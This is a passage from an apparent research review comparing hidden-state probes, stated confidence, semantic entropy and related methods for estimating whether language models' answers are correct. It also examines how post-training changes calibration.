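| Sarfati and colleagues | EF-8B | Forecasting | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sarfati and colleagues | GLM-4.7-Flash | Forecasting | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
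| Sarfati and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | Forecasting | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probe has the lower ECE in every row, but in the EF-8B row it ranks answers no better than the model's own stated confidence. When EF-8B stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. A lookup table that replaced each stated number with the observed success rate would remove most of the calibration error without access to hidden states. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". For EF-8B, that is fair if it means that the model reports its confidence on the wrong scale, but the probe found no information about errors beyond what the stated numbers contained.

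The GLM models are better evidence of unexpressed information, since the probe's AUROC is about 0.1 higher than that of the stated confidence. Part of the difference may come from the text the probe read, because GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer during its reasoning. Among the 423 responses with no such draft and a usable stated confidence, the difference shrank to 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.111). For GLM-4.5-Air, the difference was 0.110, with an interval well above zero, after the researchers removed responses that gave a probability partway through.

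None of these comparisons includes a base model, so they cannot show how much of the signal there was before post-training.

#### Knowing the question or knowing the answer

A probe can reach a high AUROC by telling easy questions from hard ones. Sarfati and colleagues found that probes reading EF-8B's hidden states at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. Such probes cannot distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question.

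Xi and colleagues measured that second ability by computing AUROC only among responses to the same question. The AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer came up. Picking the response with the highest probe score gave almost the same accuracy as a majority vote.

Orgad and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion from a similar test. When their probe chose among 30 sampled answers, accuracy rose on all three datasets, by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions. But they had grouped the questions by how often the model answered correctly, and the gains were large in groups such as "mostly incorrect", where the most common answer is wrong by definition and a majority vote is bound to do badly. Their probe also used the hidden states of the answer itself, while the probe of Xi and colleagues stopped just before the answer, which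 may partly explain the latter's weakness within questions.

Probes in both studies were poor at detecting mistakes that the model makes consistently. In a multiple-choice test by Xi and colleagues, the probe still gave an average confidence of 0.67 when Qwen chose the same wrong option in all four orderings of the options. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognize TriviaQA questions on which a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and their AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produce many different answers. These probes may therefore detect a model's uncertainty better than its errors.

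### Probes trained on something other than correctness

Two often-quoted results come from probes with a different target, and neither measures whether a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models arithmetic problems of two to four steps with the earlier steps already filled in. In one problem of each matched pair, they replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, for example by adding one or multiplying by ten, and they trained a linear probe to tell the corrupted version from the clean one. They tested four post-trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. The probe's AUROC was above 0.98 in every case, and it stayed above 0.91 on kinds of error left out of its training.

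The same probe could not predict whether a corrupted step would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53). Asking the models for their confidence was no more useful, because they almost always gave one of the two extreme values and were wrong about equally often with each.

The paper therefore offers strong evidence that models represent a fault in their input without mentioning it, but much weaker evidence about whether they represent that they are about to fail. The researchers fitted the probe to corruption, so there was little reason for its scores to differ among corrupted problems, and a probe fitted to failures might have done better. There were also few failures to predict. Each model produced 258 responses across three conditions, or 86 problems per condition, and Qwen3-4B without extended reasoning solved 29% of the clean ones. If the failure test used the same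 problems, that model could have gone from right to wrong on at most 25.

The other result comes from PING, which *Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs* introduced in 2025. PING trains a small probe on a frozen model to predict the answer to a question, and uses the probe's own probabilities as the confidence. It matched or exceeded the accuracy of the models' written answers and cut ECE by up to 96%. The confidence applies to the probe's answer, which may differ from the model's.

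PING also recovered 87% of the performance that a model had lost on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, after post-training taught it to withhold medical information. The model's written answers scored zero. Post-training can therefore suppress an answer without erasing the knowledge behind it, which makes distortion more plausible in general. The result doesn't show whether information about uncertainty also survives, however, since a model could keep all its medical knowledge and still lose any record of which parts are unreliable.

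### Reading a solution midway

Reasoning models often reach an answer, recheck it and try again, so a researcher can grade several intermediate answers within one response. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split the reasoning of six models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". They had another model find and grade the answer in each piece, and fitted a probe to the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece. All six models were post-trained. Five were Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the reasoning of its larger model R1, and the sixth was QwQ-32B, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning.

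ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across four datasets, but two probes with low ECE can perform quite differently. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems, ECE was 0.03 and the Brier score was 0.14. About 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting 77% would have scored 0.18. On a set of logic puzzles, 44% of the answers were right. ECE was 0.07 and the Brier score was 0.23, close to the 0.25 that always predicting 44% would have scored. The probe separated right answers from wrong ones poorly on the puzzles, with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.84 on MATH.

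Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the Llama model early on MATH. When they ended the reasoning at the first intermediate answer with a probe score above 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model generated 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, it generated 24% fewer tokens and accuracy fell to 88.2%. The hidden states therefore contained usable information about correctness that the model did not use to stop earlier. The main experiments do not compare the probe with stated confidence, so they do not show whether the model could have reported the same information if asked.

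They suggest that training on long reasoning may have strengthened the signal, because a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did much worse on MATH. But both models were post-trained from the same base model, and neither was trained from the other. The Instruct model's probe also had a different task, because it evaluated a different model's answers at the end of much shorter solutions.

Other mid-solution work varies the probe's target. A wrong final answer does not show whether the model could still have recovered at an earlier point, so *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also trains probes to predict the share of continuations sampled from that point that reach a right answer. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports Brier scores from 0.157 for a probe on Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for one on Qwen3-14B. Readers can infer little about discrimination from such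 scores without the models' accuracies. If a model were right 86% of the time, a constant forecast of 86% would also score about 0.12.

Question difficulty may also explain much of what these probes detect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. It found that early in the reasoning, the probes added little across questions to a baseline that included difficulty, though they still separated two answers to the same question.

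### How the labels calibrate a probe

A low ECE is less impressive in a probe than in a stated confidence, because the probe has already learned from graded answers how often the model is right. The formula for fitting it shows why. The penalty does not apply to the intercept $b$, and at the minimum the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero:

$$\sum_i (p_i - z_i) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i$$

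On its training data, the probe's average confidence therefore equals the model's accuracy, whatever the hidden states contain. If they contained only noise and the penalty pushed all the weights to zero, the probe would assign every answer a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy, like the corrected Model B in the earlier example. It would look just as well calibrated on new questions of the same difficulty.

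A probe whose average score matches the model's accuracy can still be too high on some answers and too low on others. Overfitting and the choice of loss can also break the average match on new data. Overfitting makes the probe's scores too extreme. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), medical probes ranked correct statements above incorrect ones well but had an average ECE of 0.341. Sarfati and colleagues similarly found that one kind of pooling produced overconfident probes and another did not, although both ranked answers about equally well. Zhang and colleagues weighted right and wrong answers differently in the loss because their data were unbalanced. If the weights fully balance the two classes, a probe with no useful input will predict 50% whatever the model's accuracy, so the low ECE in their study also depended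 on how they tuned the weighting.

Labels can do the same for a stated confidence. Platt scaling, a standard correction, passes a confidence $c$ through a fitted curve with two parameters:

$$\hat p = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(c) + b\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

This method uses the probe's formula with one input, the stated confidence, in place of thousands of hidden-state values. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), it reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 1B on a set of science questions from 0.687 to 0.030. Temperature scaling, which has no intercept, reduced it only to 0.262. The same paper shows that an accurate model's stated confidence can discriminate poorly between correct and incorrect answers. Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of those questions correctly, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509.

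*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) studies models trained to describe other models' activations. Using half of the labelled data to correct the confidence scores gave nearly every method a low ECE, including methods that had been more confident when wrong than when right. The paper attributes this to the correction, which "itself learns from the labels", and concludes that the methods differ mainly in AUROC once labels are available.

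### A fair comparison

Comparing a probe with a raw stated confidence therefore mixes the effect of reading hidden states with the effect of training on thousands of graded answers. To isolate the effect of reading hidden states, researchers should fit Platt scaling to the stated confidence and to the token probability, using the same answers that trained the probe, and then compare AUROC and Brier score for all three on new questions. If the probe is overconfident, it should be recalibrated too. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) follows this principle by recalibrating the forecasts of all seven models it compares. Recalibration changed no model's AUROC by more than 0.003.

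The Brier score becomes a good measure of discrimination once every method is well calibrated. Averaging the earlier formula for one group of answers over all the groups gives, with overall accuracy $\bar z$:

$$\text{BS} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \bar z(1-\bar z)$$

The calibration error here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is the variance of accuracy across the groups, which is zero if confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The last part of the Brier score depends only on the model's accuracy, so when calibration errors are near zero, a lower score means higher resolution.

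On TriviaQA, Xi and colleagues corrected Ministral's stated confidence with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step curve instead of Platt's smooth one. This reduced ECE from 0.247 to 0.020, slightly below the probe's 0.023. The probe still had a better (lower) Brier score, 0.105 compared with 0.188 for the corrected confidence. A constant forecast would score about 0.223, so resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate right from wrong answers, was roughly 0.035 for the stated confidence and more than three times as high for the probe, at 0.118.

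Elsewhere, the probes' remaining advantage is smaller or mixed. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Platt scaling reduced the ECE of four output-based signals to 0.016–0.037, generally lower than that of the probes after the same correction. A linear probe still had the best Brier score, by a small margin.

Sarfati and colleagues ran a similar test on competition mathematics with two versions of Qwen3-8B. In the version they had trained to reason and to report calibrated confidence, the probe had a higher AUROC than the best output-based signal (0.929 compared with 0.865), but the recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 compared with 0.143). In the original Qwen3-8B, the probe did better on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.894 compared with 0.752. Sarfati and colleagues call this model an "untrained base", but it is the released version,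 which its developers had already post-trained, so the test does not compare a base model with its aligned version.

When the questions change, a probe's training labels do not fully explain its calibration. Xi and colleagues trained their Qwen probe on TriviaQA, where the model was right about 73% of the time, and applied it unchanged to EntityQuestions, where the model was right 27% of the time. A probe that had learned only the average accuracy would have had an ECE of about 0.46 on EntityQuestions, but their probe's ECE was 0.014. It must have used information in the hidden states to give harder questions lower scores. Averaged over the three unfamiliar datasets, the probe's ECE was 0.056, compared with 0.274 for stated confidence corrected on TriviaQA. Probes do not always transfer this well to new subjects, but this result is stronger evidence of an internal signal than any low ECE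 on familiar questions.

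## Single-pass probes compared with repeated sampling

A correctness probe needs thousands of graded answers before it can score a new one. Repeated sampling works without grades, because the researcher asks the model the same question several times and sees how much the answers differ. This is slow, so researchers have tried to get the same information from a single pass through the network. Comparing the two methods matters for the distortion hypothesis because sampling uses only what the model writes, so a probe that does no better may provide no information beyond what the outputs already reveal.

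### Calculating semantic entropy

Different wordings of the same answer can make a model look less certain than it is. To avoid this, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group sampled answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one entails the other, which a second language model judges. In the simplest version, the probability $p_k$ of a meaning is its share of the sampled answers, and semantic entropy is

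$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose a model names the capital of Connecticut ten times, and six answers mean Hartford, three mean New Haven and one means Bridgeport. Then

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ if each had a different one. It does not depend on which meaning is right, so it would still be 0.90 if six answers had meant New Haven and three Hartford.

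Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with other methods on 30 combinations of question sets and post-trained Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a logistic regression on the model's final hidden state. That regression was a weak baseline, since probes at better-chosen layers and tokens often do much better.

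Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer. Checking all 45 pairs of samples in both directions then takes 90 entailment judgments, although comparing each new sample with one member of each existing group usually takes far fewer.

### Predicting the spread from one pass

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a linear probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness:

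1. They let the model answer a question and saved its hidden state at the end of the question or the end of the answer.
2. They sampled ten more answers and calculated their semantic entropy.
3. They labelled each entropy high or low, using the threshold that left the least variation within the two groups.
4. They fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state.

The probe doesn't require graded answers, and once trained, it needs no further samples. It distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, and did only slightly worse when it read the hidden state at the end of the question. The latter result is less surprising because the last layer's hidden state at that point fixes the probabilities of the first answer token, which determine much of the variation among samples when answers are short.

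Identifying wrong answers is a harder test for the entropy probe. Kossen and colleagues compared it with a correctness probe in six settings that combined different models and answer lengths, and neither probe matched sampling. On the question set used for training, the entropy probe's AUROC ranged from 2.0 points below the correctness probe's to 2.8 points above it. On other question sets, its AUROC was higher in all six settings, by 2.2 to 10.5 points.

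Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to read because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on outside facts and imperfect grading. A correctness probe may also learn which subjects the model is bad at in one question set, which won't help on another. The small training sets probably made this worse, since each probe was trained on at most 2,000 examples but read five layers at once, or 20,480 numbers per answer for Llama 2 7B.

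### Later comparisons with sampling

In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods on seven newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers per question for semantic entropy and trained the probes on 4,000 questions. Sampling did best on TriviaQA, while the correctness probe was slightly ahead on MMLU questions asked without answer options.

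Probes have had a larger advantage over repeated sampling in two other papers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested them on long responses, and *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

| Study | Questions | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, entropy probe | AUROC, correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
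| Farquhar and colleagues | Average of 30 combinations | 0.790 | – | 0.687 |
| Phillips and colleagues | TriviaQA | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| Phillips and colleagues | MMLU, open answers | 0.663 | 0.628 | 0.679 |
| *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* | Long responses, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.676 | – | 0.894 |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | TruthfulQA | 0.58 | – | 0.77–0.92 |

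Semantic entropy is poorly suited to long responses, since two samples can mention different facts even when the model is sure of all of them. Even perplexity, which uses the token probabilities of a single response, did better on long responses, with an AUROC of 0.731. TruthfulQA is also difficult for semantic entropy because models often repeat the misconceptions it tests, so their wrong answers vary little between samples.

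In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on right and wrong answers to two sets of multi-step questions. With only 512 training questions per setting, the network outperformed both semantic entropy and an entropy probe in AUROC and Brier score. Its inputs included statistics about the generated text as well as hidden states, so the advantage may not come entirely from the hidden states.

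### Testing an answer's stability

*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) introduced CCPS, a method that looks for signs of uncertainty inside the network without sampling more answers. It measures how easily small changes to the final hidden state would alter the model's answer.

For each token of the answer, CCPS moves the last layer's hidden state in the direction that lowers the token's probability fastest. It does this in five steps and recalculates the token probabilities after each one. It then computes 75 features, such as how far the hidden state must move before another token becomes the most likely. A small classifier, trained on graded answers, uses these features to estimate the probability that the answer is right.

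On multiple-choice MMLU, CCPS had an ECE of 0.058 to 0.065 and an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.83 across four post-trained models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. With open-ended answers, its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.71. The fine-tuning method of Kapoor and colleagues ranked these answers better than CCPS for two of the four models.

CCPS's calibration did not come only from learning an average success rate. Llama 3.1 8B answered 68% of the training questions correctly but only 34% of the harder MMLU-Pro questions. A constant forecast of 68% would have had an expected calibration error of about 0.33 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.045 for CCPS.

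The push itself adds less information than it might seem. Let $W$ be the matrix that turns the final hidden state $h$ into token scores $z = Wh$, let $p$ be the resulting probabilities, and let $e_t$ be a vector with 1 at the chosen token and 0 elsewhere. The direction of the push and the new scores are

$$g = W^{\top}(p - e_t), \qquad z' = z + \epsilon\, \frac{Wg}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

Since $W$ is fixed, the original scores already determine how the scores will change. CCPS therefore reads the model's output scores more thoroughly, but it cannot recover information that exists only in earlier layers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues present it as an alternative to checking consistency across samples that requires less computation, but they compared it only with trained and self-evaluation methods, so it is unclear whether it performs as well as sampling.

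### Averaging self-ratings over layers

Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, compared their method, EAGLE, with sampling. EAGLE asks the model to rate its answer's chance of being correct from 0 to 9. It then passes the hidden states of the last several layers through the model's final output step, averages each digit's scores across those layers, and converts the averages into probabilities. The confidence score is the average rating, weighted by those probabilities. EAGLE needs no training, though Xiao and colleagues tuned its settings on separate questions.

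These are averages over TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU for four instruction-tuned models. Self-consistency is the level of agreement among sampled answers.

| Model | ECE, semantic entropy | ECE, self-consistency | ECE, EAGLE | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, self-consistency | AUROC, EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.126 | 0.201 | 0.032 | 0.590 | 0.540 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.148 | 0.090 | 0.031 | 0.602 | 0.593 | 0.641 |
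| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.198 | 0.238 | 0.140 | 0.588 | 0.569 | 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.195 | 0.152 | 0.062 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.648 |

EAGLE improved ECE much more than AUROC in most cases. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, its ECE was 0.004 but its AUROC was only 0.551. In this case EAGLE was therefore much like the corrected Model B, whose forecasts were well calibrated but did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

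The sampling baselines were also unusually weak. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.600 on TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B, whereas Phillips and colleagues got an average of 0.804 from models of similar size or smaller. Plain P(True) reached 0.688 with Qwen2.5 7B, so most of EAGLE's lead over sampling on that model came from asking the model to evaluate its answer.

Averaging over layers helps calibration. On TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B, the average rating had an ECE of 0.188 when it used only the last layer and 0.017 when it used several. Xiao and colleagues reported only ECE for this comparison, so it is unclear whether earlier layers contain extra information about correctness or averaging them in simply makes extreme ratings more moderate.

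### Estimating confidence before the answer exists

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked how much better a probe can predict correctness from the hidden state after the model answers than before, and whether a probe could do as well before the answer. Kale first trained a probe to predict correctness from hidden states after the answer, then trained a second probe to predict the first one's confidence from the hidden state before the answer. The table gives AUROC averaged over five instruction-tuned models.

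| Questions | Ordinary probe, before answer | Distilled probe, before answer | Ordinary probe, after answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

On factual questions, ECE was 0.161 for the ordinary early probe, 0.133 for the distilled probe and 0.104 for the later probe. By the averages in the table, distillation closed 53% to 72% of the gap in AUROC, though Kale reports a lower recovery of 32% to 66%.

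Distillation probably helps in part because a probability is a more informative training target than a grade. A lucky guess and a well-known fact are both graded "right", but the later probe can give them different confidences. The gain depends on how the second probe is fitted. In a smaller test on factual questions, its ECE was 0.121 with ridge regression but 0.183 with logistic regression, which was worse than the 0.156 of an ordinary early probe. Distillation gave no consistent improvement when Kale trained the probe on one kind of question and tested it on another.

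Kale did not compare these probes with sampling, so the experiment cannot say whether they could replace it.

### What each method costs

| Method | Needed for training | Extra work per new question |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Nothing | Usually 5 to 10 extra answers, plus comparisons of meaning |
| Semantic entropy probe | Sampled answers, no grades | One small calculation |
| Correctness probe | Graded answers | One small calculation |
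| CCPS | Graded answers | One gradient and five output calculations per answer token |
| EAGLE | Nothing, apart from tuning | One self-rating prompt |
| Future Confidence Distillation | Graded answers | One small calculation, before answering |

Kale estimates that reading confidence after the answer costs 2.2 to 2.5 times as much as reading it before. Most of that cost comes from generating the answer, so reading confidence early saves money only if the system might use the result to avoid answering, for instance by passing the question to a stronger model. If the model will answer anyway, the later, more accurate reading adds little to the cost.

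### When a model repeats its mistakes

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning, and a probe trained to predict it estimates the same quantity. This variation is a sign of error only if the model's wrong answers differ from sample to sample. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help with consistent mistakes, such as those a model learns from false statements in its training data.

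In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested each detection method separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied across samples, using four models and two question sets. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer.

| Method | AUROC, varied errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
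| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Correctness probe, same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Correctness probe, other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The failure of semantic entropy follows almost from the definition. If every wrong answer has an entropy of zero, it can at best tie with a right answer. When a share $v$ of the right answers has some variation, the AUROC is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-v)$, which cannot exceed 0.5. (The few slightly higher scores suggest that the entropy came from different samples than those used to select the errors.)

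This helps explain why sampling does well in some studies and badly in others. If self-consistent errors make up a share $w$ of all errors, and both kinds are compared with the same right answers, then

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{varied}} + w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{self-consistent}}$$

With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.92 on varied errors and 0.52 on self-consistent ones. Its overall AUROC would be 0.84 if 20% of errors were self-consistent and 0.68 if 60% were. The correctness probe's would be 0.90 and 0.85, respectively, although this calculation somewhat favors the probe because Tan and colleagues trained a separate one for each kind of error.

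Self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer across repeated samples, may make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. Among Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied across samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

An entropy probe that agrees with sampling shows only that the hidden states contain information that repeated answers also reveal. A correctness probe that works on self-consistent errors is better evidence of unexpressed information, because the samples agree with each other and so don't reveal the error. However, P(True) detected some of these errors, which means the models could partly express the information when asked whether their answers were true.

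Much of the probe's signal may come from features of the question and answer that any language model would represent, rather than from anything specific to the model that made the mistake. On self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on that model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. When Tan and colleagues gave the same questions and answers to Llama 3.2 3B and fitted a probe to its hidden states, the AUROC was 0.813.

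Post-training can make sampling less informative by making a model's answers more alike. In one comparison, discussed later with the layer readings, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.51 after post-training. Training a model to state its confidence may not solve the problem, since its stated confidence can also come to follow output consistency. An entropy probe fitted to a post-trained model with this problem would learn to predict a score that no longer indicates error, even if the hidden states still distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

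## The same model before and after post-training

To find out whether post-training has weakened a model's internal information about its errors, researchers have to compare the aligned model with its own base version. But most researchers who have made this comparison looked only at outputs or probed for something else, such as whether a statement is true.

### A repair with one number

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues made one of the earliest comparisons as a side experiment. They tested an assistant trained from their base models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training, and found that its probabilities were badly miscalibrated. Temperature scaling, which here meant dividing every option's score by 2.5 before converting the scores to probabilities, largely fixed this on three evaluations. With two options, this turns 99% confidence into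 86% and 90% into 71%.

If reinforcement learning had only multiplied every score by 2.5, the correction would restore the base model's probabilities exactly. Kadavath and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which they expect reinforcement learning to concentrate a model's predictions on the behaviour that earns the most reward. They note that RLHF models had also resembled a base model at a lower temperature in earlier tests of gender bias.

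The correction uses a single number shared by three evaluations, so it cannot add information about which answers are right or encode the model's average accuracy on each evaluation. Any information about correctness in the corrected probabilities was therefore already in the uncorrected ones. This is the mildest form of distortion, because the signal remained in the output and only its scale was wrong.

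The experiment does not show that RLHF preserved the whole signal. Kadavath and colleagues published calibration curves for the RLHF model but no AUROC, so the model may still have become worse at ranking answers. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause problems that adjusting the temperature cannot fix. This may have happened to the post-trained models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, whose confidences barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

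Calibration also depends on the training method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in several ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses, made calibration worse. For trivia and school mathematics, the worse response in each DPO pair was an empty string, so the model learned to prefer any answer to an empty one and never saw a right answer paired with a wrong one. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment compares training methods but does not measure the full change from a base model. Huang and colleagues followed complete lineages from the base model and found that confident errors became more common at each stage.

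### Probing for truth in both versions

Du, Li and colleagues looked inside matched models in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). They compared the base, fine-tuned and fully post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on short statements such as "The city of New York is in the United States". For each version, they computed a truthfulness direction, the difference between the average hidden state for true statements and the average for false ones:

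$$t = \bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}}$$

A probe then scores a new statement by $\sigma(h \cdot t)$. The directions were very similar across versions. Du and colleagues built each probe from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth, and they also applied the base model's probe, unchanged, to the post-trained models. These are the accuracies for Llama:

| Statements about | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model |
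|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

A probe trained on the base model works about as well on the post-trained model as the post-trained model's own probe does. The base model's direction is also about as effective for steering the post-trained model as that model's own direction. Post-training therefore preserved the distinction between true and false statements in a form that a probe trained on the base model can still detect.

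However, recognizing a false statement is a different task from predicting one's own errors. Researchers wrote these statements, and the false ones contradict facts the model has mostly learned. A model's own wrong answer is the one it ranked above all the alternatives. If the model has learned a misconception, its answer may well fall on the "true" side of the direction. Du and colleagues' result shows that an aligned model's beliefs can still be read, but it doesn't show whether its uncertainty can. The prompts also included four statements already marked TRUE or FALSE and ended just where the model had to write its own verdict, so the direction may partly capture the word the model is about to produce.

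Du and colleagues also looked for the source of the difference in confidence. They examined entropy neurons, which are units in the last layer that have large output weights but little effect on which token ranks first. These neurons scale all the scores up or down, much as a temperature does, so they could plausibly cause the kind of distortion that Kadavath and colleagues corrected. Du and colleagues identified ten such neurons in each model and found that the base and post-trained versions shared most of them, with very similar weights. They conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence, but this slightly overstates the evidence, because they compared the neurons' output weights and not how strongly the neurons fire. Post-training could leave these neurons in place and still change the signals that reach them.

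A direction can also rotate without losing information. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes that separate harmful prompts from ones that only look harmful. When probes from four base models were applied unchanged to the instruction-tuned versions, their AUROC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027, even though the models' own safety directions had rotated. Low similarity between the base and aligned directions is therefore weak evidence that information has been lost.

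#### The same representation, read differently

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) combined more of the necessary tests than any other study. It compared how well six base models and their post-trained versions could tell whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Probes on the hidden states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts backwards. Post-training lowered the answers' $d'$ by 0.34 on average, where $d'$ is the distance in standard deviations between a judge's evidence for one class and for the other, and zero is chance.

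Two of the model families have public checkpoints from each stage of training, and there the change came during supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock then used activation patching, copying hidden states from one checkpoint into the other. From the middle layers on, the states at the tokens after the text carried the change across, and the states of the text itself did not. Both checkpoints had represented the text in much the same way at that depth, and the later tokens drew on it differently. (In earlier layers, the text's own states contributed in one of the two models.)

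In a second task, Laubrock asked the models whether statements were true, including some that contained a negation. Probes were perfect or nearly perfect in every model, but several base models answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. Post-training can thus improve or worsen a model's judgments without changing the information that probes find inside it.

This is the clearest demonstration of distortion in real models, but Laubrock chose authorship partly because all the evidence is in the text, so the model does not need to recall facts as it would to answer a trivia question correctly. A signal that the model recomputes from each prompt may also be harder to erase than one that depends on what it learned about its own knowledge.

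### Stated confidence and token probability

Another way to look for distortion is to check whether two measures of a model's confidence still agree after post-training. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the probability of the chosen option in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight classification tasks. The two measures had a weak positive correlation in base models ($r = 0.26$) and almost no correlation in instruction-tuned models ($r = -0.005$).

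To get these two figures, the researchers averaged each kind of confidence over all the questions in each combination of task, model and prompt, then correlated the averages across combinations. For single questions, which matter more to a user, the order is reversed, with a mean correlation of 0.172 for instruction-tuned models and 0.118 for base models. That difference was just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.054$). On two tasks with open answers, instruction-tuned models' stated confidence usually followed semantic entropy more closely than base models' did.

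Compression explains much of this. Instruction-tuned models often put nearly all the probability on one option and report confidence near the top of the scale, so neither measure can vary much. If stated confidence rises linearly with token probability, plus some unrelated variation, shrinking the spread of the token probabilities to a third lowers a correlation of 0.26 to about 0.09, even though the relation between the two hasn't changed.

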